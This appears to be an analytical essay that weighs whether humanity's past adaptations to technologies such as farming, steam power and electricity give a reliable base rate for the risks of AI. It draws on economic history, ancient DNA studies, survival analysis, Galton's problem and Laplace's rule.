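Recent genetic evidence on why the Neanderthals died out is mixed. *What Killed the Neanderthals?* (Kuta, 2026) reports that most late Neanderthals came from the same lineage and had very similar DNA, which may have contributed to their extinction. However, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) describes an analysis of 27 individuals from Belgium and France that found almost no mating between close relatives shortly before they died out. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* also reports that late Neanderthals in that region had no significant increase in harmful mutations over earlier ones.

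Climate alone is not a very convincing explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk by the time they vanished, but it had been about as small roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived both times. In the model described in *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026), climate rarely drove them extinct unless the incoming population of *Homo sapiens* grew large.

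These results make it likely that the newcomers mattered, but not that their tools did. The newcomers' greater numbers might have been enough, and interbreeding may also have contributed. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* explores how repeated small migrations could have led to Neanderthals being absorbed into the larger population. Many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. If Neanderthals were absorbed in this way, they would partly resemble the states that merged with their neighbours.

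Sahlins (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, warns that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of their own time. People worried about AI should therefore be careful about seeing the Neanderthals as victims of a more intelligent rival. In a count of technologies, their disappearance should be listed as unresolved, like the bronze swords of the Late Bronze Age.

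Neanderthals may still be relevant for anyone who thinks AI systems might one day compete with people. The 23 technologies in the catalogue were all things that humans used, whereas Neanderthals encountered a population that could pursue its own aims and multiply. Their fate can't supply a base rate, but it is a closer comparison for that scenario than the steam engine.

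## How does the time window change the verdict?

The verdict on a technology can depend on when the forecaster looks. Similarly, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both lived in Europe for several thousand years, so someone counting human species there 43,000 years ago would have found two, but someone counting a few thousand years later would have found one.

The verdict can reverse if the forecaster changes the window's start date, its end date, or the comparison path, which is an estimate of what would have happened in those years without the technology. Suppose machines spread through a region from about 1750, and average income there is 100 in 1700, 120 in 1750, 110 in 1800 and 150 in 1850. Income falls between 1750 and 1800, but a window that starts in 1700 or ends in 1850 shows a rise.

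- Between 1750 and 1800 income falls from 120 to 110, so the region fails.
- If the window ends in 1850 instead, income rises to 150 and the region succeeds.
- If the window starts in 1700, because a few workshops already had machines, income rises from 100 to 110 by 1800 and the region succeeds.
- If bad harvests would have cut income to 90 by 1800 without the machines, an income of 110 is a success even in the original window.

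### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels published a book accusing English industrialists of growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named after him a period when British wages lagged behind output. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

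Compounding Allen's yearly growth rates from 1800 shows how much the end date matters:

| End of window | Output per worker since 1800 | Average real wage since 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 | +21% | 0% |
| 1860 | +69% | +29% |
| 1900 | +154% | +145% |

Allen thinks the technology both caused the pause and ended it. With the new machines, workers could use more capital than was available, so the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of these profits in more mills, houses and railways. Once the stock of capital had caught up, further improvements in technology raised wages too.

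Other historians attribute part of the pause to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause's timing without those events. This is some evidence for his view, but he calibrated the model to the same history it explains.

The size of the pause is also in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840 and found growth of 39% in output per worker and, using Allen's own price index, 18% in real wages. Allen's original figure of 12% for wages came from Feinstein (1998), *Pessimism Perpetuated*. After also adjusting for unemployment, family size and the costs of urban life, Feinstein concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

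Gregory Clark's wage series rises by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, more than output per worker rose. Much of the gap between his series and Feinstein's comes from their different price estimates. Allen's *Pessimism preserved* (2007) combined what he considered the best parts of both price indexes, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen adds that even Clark's index has a pause, though a milder one.

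A third series, from Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2019), rises by 35%. Most estimates of yearly income start from daily wages, but nobody knows how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf avoided this problem by using payments to workers hired by the year. They attribute early growth to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more. A family that earns 20% more by working 20% more days has gained much less than its income suggests.

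These studies also raise doubts about the start date. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, dates the end of technological stagnation to about 1640, and Humphries and Weisdorf date the start of modern growth more than two centuries earlier than usual. If growth was already under way, then by starting the window at Watt's steam engine we may credit machines with gains that would have come anyway.

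According to an Econlib article, historians now argue about when industrialisation made people better off, no longer whether it did. Pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists date it to the 1810s or 1820s at the latest. Their agreement that living standards eventually rose may reassure optimists about AI, but the timing mattered more to people working in those decades.

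Even slow wage growth could count as a success if wages would otherwise have fallen. Britain's population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13% a year over the next 50 years. According to Crafts, growth above about 0.5% a year would have pushed wages down before industrialisation. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than it would have had if its population had grown by 0.5% a year from 1770. If each extra 1% of population had lowered wages by 0.7%, as in earlier times, wages would have fallen by about 25%. Instead they rose by 11.6%, which left them almost 50% higher than if they had fallen that far (1.116 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.49). *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) also suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome in the circumstances.

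This argument assumes the population would have grown as fast without industry. If jobs in the new towns encouraged people to marry earlier, industrialisation caused some of the population pressure it then relieved.

Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. He calculates the share by comparing wages with the prices of what workers produced, rather than the prices of what they bought. British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, so an employer could have to sell considerably more cloth to pay a wage that bought only a little more bread. On this basis, workers' share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. Profits gained mostly at the expense of landowners. If Crafts is right, workers' living standards rose slowly mainly because the whole economy grew slowly, and some of the benefit of cheap cloth went to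 foreign buyers.

Adult heights can be used to check the wage data, because children who are badly fed or often ill tend to become shorter adults. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used the records of British military recruits. They found that average height rose for men born up to about the 1820s and then fell for several decades. John Komlos found in similar records that heights were already falling in the late eighteenth century. But the recruits were volunteers, and Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz pointed out in 2017 that taller and healthier men may stop enlisting when civilian jobs improve, so recruits can become shorter even if the population doesn't. The height data are therefore consistent with a pause but can't date it reliably.

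By Allen's figures, the pause lasted for most of a working life. Someone who started work at ten in 1800 turned 40 in 1830, when the average real wage was no higher than in 1800. The average was 29% higher by 1860, when that person would have been 70. Handloom weavers did far worse than the average.

### The delay before electricity paid off

Short windows can also understate a technology's benefits. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

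Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing then jumped, from under 1% a year in the previous two decades to about 5% a year in the 1920s. (These figures are for total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together.)

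David argues that most of the gain had to wait until owners rebuilt their factories around separate motors, and that firms put up new buildings only occasionally. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same drive shafts, which saved some fuel but left the layout unchanged. A 30-year window from 1882 would have closed in 1912, before most of the benefit arrived.

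Computers followed a similar path for a while. American labour productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, then slowed after about 2004. An economist could therefore have called computers a disappointment in 1990, a success in 2004 and something in between in 2014.

Arguing that gains are delayed is risky, though, because anyone can use the same argument to defend a technology that has produced nothing. David warned against taking the parallel too literally. A forecaster who expects delayed gains should say beforehand how long to wait and what result would count against the claim. Productivity is also only one outcome, and a factory owner's gains in the 1920s show little about how the workers whose jobs the new layout removed fared.

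### Farming after 500 years, 5,000 years and today

Farming has had much longer to pay off than electricity, and it may have made life harder at first. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, than foraging, as the full title puts it, compared the food that people obtained from an hour's work. He used data on recent foragers and on farmers with only hand tools. For the farmers, the calculation was roughly

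return = edible calories ÷ (hours in the field + hours processing grain + hours replacing seed and storage losses).

Farmers got about 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foragers 1,662. Farmers also had to wait for the harvest and risked hunger if one of their few crops failed. Adjusting for this delay and risk lowers the figures to 951 and 1,628, so farming returned about 58% as much as foraging.

Recent peoples are an imperfect guide to the Stone Age, but most of the biases Bowles lists favour the farmers. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while modern foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want.

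Farming could still have spread, in stages. A forager might plant a few crops instead of searching for the least rewarding wild foods. Groups that came to depend on farming moved around less, which made it easier to raise many children. They also had reason to arm themselves, because they had stored food to defend. Their greater numbers helped them push neighbours off the land. In that case, the fact that people adopted farming is not evidence that it improved their lives.

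The first farmers often seem to have grown up in poor conditions. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the skeletons of 407 adults who lived in Central and Southeast Europe between about 7100 BC and AD 850. Early farmers were shorter and lighter than the foragers before them and the farmers after them. They also had shorter shins relative to their thighs, another sign of poor growth. Recovery took about 6,000 years and was clearest among Central European women.

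The pattern is common but not universal. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining stature in 14 analyses from several continents. Elsewhere height stayed the same or rose, and in some places it rose slightly at first and then declined for a long time. A historian who looked only at the early increase would reach the wrong verdict about those places.

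But height depends on more than health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's height. Predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived and rose again later, partly because people with genes for greater height moved in from the steppe. Ancestry may therefore explain some of the fall and recovery in the skeletons' height. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that bodies may also have put energy into reproduction instead of growth. The foragers Macintosh and colleagues measured were also unusual, because they lived beside the Danube and had plenty of fish. But the early farmers' bones and teeth have other signs of childhood illness and stress, so poor conditions probably explain part of the difference in height.

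Population also rose unevenly. Archaeologists have used nearly 8,000 radiocarbon dates from 12 European regions as a rough guide to how many people lived there. In ten of the regions, numbers rose significantly when farming arrived and later fell back. Some falls were about 30–60%, comparable to the Black Death. Changes in climate did not explain them, though disease or exhausted soil might, and some people may have moved away. In *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023) note that the remains of settlements show the same recurring pattern, and they consider conflict as another possible cause.

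The foragers mostly disappeared as separate peoples. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a dividing line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, west of which people of Anatolian ancestry largely replaced local foragers. The replacement began in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and reached Denmark about 5,900 years ago. But *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found that the same population lived around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine for more than 4,000 years.

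Replacement was often slow and incomplete. According to *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*, farmers and foragers there had children together over three millennia, and some foragers without farmer ancestry still lived nearby in 4300 BC. Ancient DNA can't show how many foragers died through violence or disease and how many were simply outnumbered. In *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) found that newcomers with steppe ancestry replaced Denmark's first farmers in turn, after only about 1,000 years. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that Bantu-speaking farmers displaced foragers across eastern Africa, although the Hadza of Tanzania still carry some of the older ancestry.

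The table codes Central Europe from about 5500 BC, when farming began to spread there.

| Outcome | After 500 years | After 5,000 years | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local foragers survive as a group | Failing, with some groups left | Failure | Failure |
| Farmers are as healthy as earlier foragers, judged by body size | Failure | Partial recovery | Success |
| The population is larger | Success, before sharp falls in many regions | Success | Success |

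A longer window can't improve the verdict on the foragers, because people who have disappeared can't benefit from later gains. The verdict on health does improve, but not because of farming alone. The 5,000-year window also includes the plough, bronze and iron, and the window to today adds sanitation and vaccines.

Modern medicine and the plagues of crowded cities could hardly have developed without farming. The limit on how far to trace causes therefore matters most in long windows, because without it we would end up measuring all of later history.

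### Cases that are still open

The effects of some technologies are still unfolding. Coal, oil and gas powered most of the modern technologies in the standard catalogues, and we have already had much of the benefit. The world has warmed by more than 1°C since the late nineteenth century, largely because of these fuels, and the carbon dioxide they release affects the climate for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated in 2021 that sea level would rise by about two to three metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stopped at 1.5°C.

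Fossil fuels are therefore a right-censored case, meaning the data end before the final outcome is known. Calling them a success today would count the benefits so far but leave out future damage, while calling them a failure would assume that people will not limit the damage or adapt to it. If the outcome includes climate damage, it is also unknown for at least seven of the 24 technologies in the catalogue, because they have depended heavily on fossil fuels: the steam engine, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity, motor vehicle and aeroplane.

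Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958, as part of the survival analysis that researchers have since applied to ageing states. Each patient counts towards the estimate for as long as doctors observed them and then leaves the calculation. The estimated chance of lasting to a given time is

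*S* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …,

with one bracket for each time at which a failure occurred. In each bracket, *d* is the number of failures at that time and *n* is the number of cases still under observation just before it.

In a hypothetical group of ten societies that adopted a technology, three collapsed, after 40, 80 and 150 years. Three others adopted it recently, so their records stop after 60, 60 and 100 years without a collapse. The remaining four have lasted for 200 years.

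| Year of collapse | Societies still under observation | Chance of lasting beyond that year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 80 | 7 | 90% × 6/7 ≈ 77% |
| 150 | 5 | 77% × 4/5 ≈ 62% |

The estimated chance of lasting 200 years is 62%. It would be 70% if the three unfinished cases counted as successes, 40% if they counted as failures, and 57% if they were dropped. The method takes into account that two of these three societies lasted 60 years and the other lasted 100, without guessing whether they will reach 200.

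Survival analysis assumes that unfinished cases face the same future risk as older cases that researchers have followed for longer. This is doubtful for fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide accumulates and the damage grows with it. A society that has burned coal safely for a century does not face the same risk as one that had done so a century earlier. Survival analysis can represent a risk that rises over time, but researchers would need data on the later years, which nobody has.

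We can answer a narrow question with a time limit even when a transition is arguably unfinished, as farming is because it still erodes soil and printing is because it still spreads lies. For example, we already know that Britain did not collapse within 100 years of adopting steam power, but whether steam power was good for humanity still depends partly on what happens to the climate.

### Whose time horizon counts?

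The choice of window is partly a moral one, because a transition harms some people and benefits others. Engels was broadly right about the previous forty years if the pessimistic wage series are correct. But he wrote just as wages were beginning to grow in line with output, and he, Ricardo and Marx all expected them to stagnate. People living through a transition know how it is affecting them, but that gives them no special insight into how it will end.

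A window as long as a working life is more useful than a century for deciding whether to help people during a transition. Parliament, for example, could not wait for the wage data of 1900 before deciding whether to help people who were hungry in 1820.

Descendants can see more of a transition's benefits, but their judgement is biased. People who died without children have no descendants to object on their behalf. Large transitions also change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born afterwards would not otherwise have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A person today can be glad that Britain industrialised, but can't say that it made them better off.

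Later winners also cannot directly pay earlier losers the compensation imagined in the Kaldor–Hicks test. A government can approximate this by borrowing to support the losers and leaving richer generations to repay the debt. Britain borrowed heavily to fight Napoleon, so it could probably have done more for displaced spinners and weavers if Parliament had wanted to.

Later historians know the most about how a transition turned out, but that knowledge also makes it easy to choose dates that suit their argument. A history of European industry that ends in 1913 leaves out two world wars fought with industrial weapons, while one that ends in 1945 leaves out the rapid rise in living standards that followed.

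Economists sometimes weigh generations with a discount rate, which reduces the value of later gains by a fixed percentage each year. At 1% a year, a gain that arrives after 500 years counts for about 1/145 of the same gain today, so the hardships of the first farmers would dominate the verdict on farming. At 0%, the billions of people alive now would easily outweigh the first farmers. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it was ethically indefensible to give later people's enjoyment less weight merely because it comes later. Even if he was right, treating generations equally doesn't settle whether large gains for some people can justify severe losses for others.

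Fixing several time windows in advance and reporting a verdict for each is better than searching for a single correct window. Starting from 1800, Allen's figures show no gain for the average British worker after 30 years and a large gain after 100. A 15-year-old choosing a trade in 1800 would have needed the 30-year result.

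## How much can a few connected cases tell us?

Once a forecaster has chosen the cases, the outcome and the time window, the result is a short list of successes and failures. Suppose this list is as favourable to optimists as possible. The forecaster takes all 24 technologies in the longest catalogue and codes every one as a success, even though nanotechnology is too new to judge. The real record is worse, as the fates of hand spinners and the Kingdom of Benin show, but assuming a perfect one lets us work out the most that 24 cases could prove.

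### What a perfect record would show

If every transition has the same chance *f* of ending in failure, the chance of 24 successes in a row is

(1 − *f*)²⁴.

A failure rate of 5% would produce a perfect record 29% of the time, so the record hardly counts against it. A rate of 20% would produce one less than once in 200 attempts. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and the failure rate that gives a perfect record exactly that chance is

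1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%.

This is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three is a quicker way to approximate it: divide 3 by the number of cases. It gives 12.5% here and gets more accurate with more cases.

The upper bound is the highest rate that fits the record tolerably well, so it is too high to be a best guess. For a best guess, many forecasters use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century:

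chance that the next case fails = (failures + 1) ÷ (cases + 2).

With no failures in 24 cases, the rule gives a failure risk of 1/26, or about 3.8%. It starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the record. The estimated risk is therefore never exactly zero.

Both calculations assume that the failure rate is constant and that the cases are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on another. The rate could easily have changed, since societies may have become better at coping or technologies may have become more dangerous. If the first 23 technologies each had a 1% chance of failure and the 24th had a 50% chance, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing no failures (0.99²³ × 0.5). Laplace's rule would then put the risk from another technology like the 24th at 3.8% instead of 50%.

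### Galton's problem

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. Many technologies in the catalogue depend on earlier ones, as railways did on steam engines. Societies also copy one another. In 1871 Japan's new government sent dozens of officials to America and Europe to study factories, schools and laws, so Japan's success owed something to earlier successes there. Conquerors impose their technology and institutions on the people they defeat, which can make one empire look like many separate cases. Later transitions benefit from what earlier ones left behind. After dial telephones arrived, many young American women were able to become typists because public high schools already taught typing.

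Anthropologists have known about this difficulty since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies, later published as *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*. Francis Galton, a statistician in the audience, asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If several had taken a custom from a common source, he said, they were copies of one original. *Parasites and politics*, a paper on cross-cultural research, notes that most people in the field know about "Galton's problem" but have had few effective solutions.

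Two things can be correlated across connected cases even when neither causes the other. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example that countries with more IKEA stores tend to have more Nobel prizes. Both are common in northern Europe, and counting each country there separately makes the link look much better supported than it is.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other but neighbouring nations tended to have similar values. An ordinary statistical test should find a false link about 5% of the time. It found one up to 77% of the time when neighbours were very similar on both variables, and up to 36% of the time when the similarity came from shared cultural ancestry instead.

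Published studies seldom deal with this problem. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited articles and estimated that only 5% of the individual analyses of economic development, and 1% of those of cultural values, tried to control for connections between nations. When they repeated 12 published analyses with better controls for these connections, half of the results became compatible with no link between the variables studied.

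Economic historians have had a similar argument about "persistence" studies, which link conditions today to events in the same places long ago. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raised the possibility that many of the striking results came from similarities between neighbouring places. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, illustrated this with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square. They gave each town two random numbers, one for its history and one for its present. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but within each set nearby towns had similar values. In 38% of simulations, a standard test found a statistically significant link between the two sets.

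In that example, the variance of the average across the 250 towns was about 20 times what it would have been if the towns were independent. The 250 towns therefore gave about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Conley and Kelly then reanalysed 30 published persistence studies, most of which had reported overwhelming statistical support. Only two were still significant at the usual 5% level. The effects in the other 28 may be real, as Conley and Kelly emphasise, but the data can't show whether they are. Among the notable persistence studies they mention is Nunn's work linking the slave trades to African poverty today. Their paper does not try to disprove any single study, but it is a reason to be less confident about that long-run effect. It does not affect the evidence on how many people slave traders took.

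### Counting the information instead of the cases

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the connected ones. If the cases fall into clusters of equal size, the formula is

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number in each cluster and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster. A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. The formula contains *m* − 1 because each case has that many companions in its cluster, and each of them partly repeats its information.

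Suppose the 24 technologies form four clusters of six. The steam engine, factory system, railway and iron steamship would belong in the same cluster. If the correlation within each cluster is 0.5, the effective sample size is 24 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 7. With this sample size, the earlier calculations give an upper bound of about 35%, three times the original. The table shows results for other correlations.

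| Correlation within clusters | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on failure rate | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 35% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 46% | 15% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% | 17% |

The correlation of 0.5 and the clusters are both assumptions. Researchers can't estimate the correlation from a perfect record, because they would need to check whether failures tend to occur together. The 24 successes would look the same whether the technologies were independent or all depended on the same lucky circumstance. A forecaster has to choose the correlation using historical knowledge, and should report the result for several values.

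One way around the problem is to choose distantly related cases. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures that avoids close relatives, but Claessens and colleagues point out that some connections remain and that a smaller sample makes real patterns harder to detect. Taking one technology from each of the four clusters would leave four cases and an upper bound of 53%, even if the technologies within each cluster were only weakly related.

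### Why splitting a case adds so little

A forecaster who wants more data might count each country separately, so that the adoption of steam power in 20 countries becomes 20 cases. If the correlation between the countries' outcomes, *ρ*, is 0.5, those 20 cases carry as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent cases. A hundred countries would be equivalent to about 1.98 independent cases, and the total can never exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, which is 2 in this example.

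Splitting each of the 24 transitions into 50 national cases would give 1,200 cases. With the same correlation, these would be equivalent to about 47 independent cases if the technologies were independent of one another. The actual number is lower because countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next.

The correlation between societies' outcomes is probably well below 1, because electricity's results varied so much between industrial countries. Separate entries for each society are still useful for finding failures, but a forecaster should not treat the number of entries as the sample size.

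### Gods, missing data and a retraction

The rows also have to contain real observations. A dispute over Seshat, the database behind some of the evidence on collapses, shows how much can go wrong when they don't.

The dispute is about the "Big Gods" hypothesis, which holds that belief in gods who punish people for mistreating others helped strangers cooperate, and so allowed societies to grow. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, tested whether this belief came before the growth. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, they used records of 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They concluded that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies reached about a million people, too late to explain the growth.

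Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the original article's data and code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Of the 801 observations on moralising gods, Seshat's researchers had marked 490, or 61%, as unknown or suspected unknown. The code turned every unknown into an absence, which the original article did not mention. In the 12 regions central to the analysis, only one observation from before the gods first appeared was a known absence.

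Most of the unknowns came from small societies without writing, so this decision largely determined the result. In the data for Hawaii, for example, moralising gods first appeared when Europeans arrived and wrote down what people believed. When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknowns or filled them in by standard methods, the gods came before the growth in complexity. Moving each first appearance back by just one century also reversed the original finding.

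Savage (2019), in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, replied for the original team. He pointed out that in six of the 12 regions, the beliefs had arrived from societies that were already complex. Moving the date back by a century in Japan, for example, would put Buddhism there before anyone had brought it. To reverse the result in even half of the other six regions, the beliefs would have to be at least 500 years older than the records.

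That was a good objection to moving all 12 dates, but it also meant that half of the regions had copied their gods or had them imposed, which is Galton's problem again. In their published critique, Beheim and colleagues repeated the test on the other six regions and found no significant difference between growth before and after the gods appeared. Moving the dates back by 300 years put the gods first again.

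Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted their article in July 2021. Retraction Watch (2021) reported that their own reanalysis had weakened their conclusions. But in a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (2022), they wrote that fixing the errors did not significantly change the main finding. A companion analysis concluded that warfare and productive farming had driven the growth of both complex societies and moralising religion.

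The new work separates "unknown" from "inferred absent", which means that experts could infer from evidence that a belief was missing. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) say in *Big Gods and big science* that they wrote 210 pages of narratives to support these judgements. They inferred that morality was not the main concern of religion in the ancient Paris Basin, because it wasn't the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. They left the value unknown for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta because they found too little evidence either way.

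In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) criticize every stage of the new analysis and regard the question as unresolved. Turchin and colleagues reply that these critics ignored the narratives. The dispute continued in 2024, when Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues, in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, answered another set of critiques.

The corrected analysis is better than the retracted one because other researchers can check the reason for each inference. But neither side has much direct evidence about early beliefs. The figures in the critique imply that only about a dozen of the 311 known observations in the original data recorded moralising gods as absent. An analysis that drops the unknowns therefore includes very few societies without moralising gods.

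Forecasters face the same choice when they count failures to adapt. Suppose that 15 of the 24 transitions, about the same proportion as in the Seshat data, have left too little evidence to judge, and that the other nine were successes. There are several ways to handle them:

| Treatment of the 15 unknown cases | Failures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code them as successes | 0 of 24 | Upper bound of 12% |
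| Leave them out | 0 of 9 | Upper bound of 28% |
| Code them as failures | 15 of 24 | Observed failure rate of 63% |

Counting undocumented cases as successes repeats the retracted article's mistake of treating the lack of a recorded failure as a success. Leaving these cases out is safe only if they failed about as often as the documented ones, which survivorship bias makes unlikely. Coding them all as failures is equally arbitrary, because many small societies never wrote anything down. A forecaster can argue for coding a case as an "inferred success", for example where excavations show continuous settlement and healthy skeletons, but should write down the reasons so that others can dispute them.

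### Priors and the definition of a trial

When data are few, the answer also depends heavily on the forecaster's prior, which is what they believed before seeing the data. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, shows this in a forecast of when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. If the trials began in 1956, when AI became a field of research, there had been 65 failures by 2021. Laplace's rule would then put the chance of AGI in the next year at 1 in 67. But the same rule would have given an absurd 1 in 2 chance in the field's first year, so Davidson chose more cautious starting assumptions.

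He also tried other definitions of a trial, such as a year of work by one researcher or a given increase in the computing power used to develop AI. These give more weight to recent years, because far more researchers and computing power have been devoted to AI in that time. His central estimate was about an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He deliberately used very little evidence about progress in AI, so the estimate is now more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast.

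The same approach works for failures to adapt. A forecaster can start with a number of imaginary cases, one of which is a failure, and then add the real ones. Laplace's rule uses two imaginary cases, but someone who thinks failure is rare might use 10 or 100. The table shows the resulting chance that the next transition fails after three, seven or 24 real cases without a failure. Three is the number of changes in Hanson's growth model, counting the start of hunting.

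| Imaginary cases, including one failure | After 3 real successes | After 7 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest after three cases, and still nearly five times the lowest after 24. In the bottom row, the forecaster assumed a risk of 1%, and the real cases barely changed that estimate.

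The definition of a trial matters at least as much, because it changes the risk we infer from humanity having survived every technology so far. If each of the 24 technologies is a trial, Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next one at 3.8%. If each year since people first domesticated plants is a trial, there have been about 11,000 successes, and the risk over a 30-year transition is only about 0.3%. If we count years only from Watt's steam engine patent of 1769, the 30-year risk is about 10%.

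A commenter on the forum version of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that there is no clear "first trial" and called the method useless. Technologies also lack a clear first trial, since nobody can say why the trials should begin with farming and not with fire or stone tools, which would add more successes. But the method is still useful because it shows how far a forecast depends on arbitrary choices. The 3.8% would have looked much more solid than it is if it had appeared alone.

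### Weak evidence is still evidence

Optimists can accept all of this and still reply, correctly, that a short, connected record is better than no record. Suppose one person thinks that major technologies ruin the societies that adopt them half the time, and another puts the failure rate at 5%. Even if 24 successes count as only seven independent ones, a perfect record is about 89 times as likely at the 5% rate as at the 50% rate (0.95⁷ ÷ 0.5⁷). Pessimists also have to accept the limits of small samples, since anyone who predicts disaster from the fate of the Neanderthals is relying on one disputed case.

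A record that can rule out very high failure rates may still do little to distinguish between lower ones. Seven successes are only about twice as likely if the failure rate is 1% as they are if it is 10% (0.99⁷ ÷ 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.9). A forecaster who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance. The difference between 1% and 10% might not matter much if failure meant a few years of lower wages, but it would matter enormously if failure meant the permanent loss of human control.

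## Is AI similar enough to past technologies for the base rate to apply?

Even a perfect record of adapting to earlier technologies would be a poor guide to AI if AI lacked whatever made them manageable, just as a century of safely carrying cars doesn't show that a bridge can carry a train.

### Tests of whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Before chatbots became popular, economists had begun testing whether AI is a general purpose technology. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used online job adverts to compare emerging technologies. Adverts can show which industries want a technology while it is still spreading, whereas most earlier tests relied on hindsight. They found that machine learning and related data-science tools were relatively likely to be general purpose technologies.

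For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues asked human raters and the AI model GPT-4 which job tasks a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people do in half the time or less without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. This is good evidence that language models could be pervasive, but it measures only potential effects, and pervasiveness is only one of the criteria.

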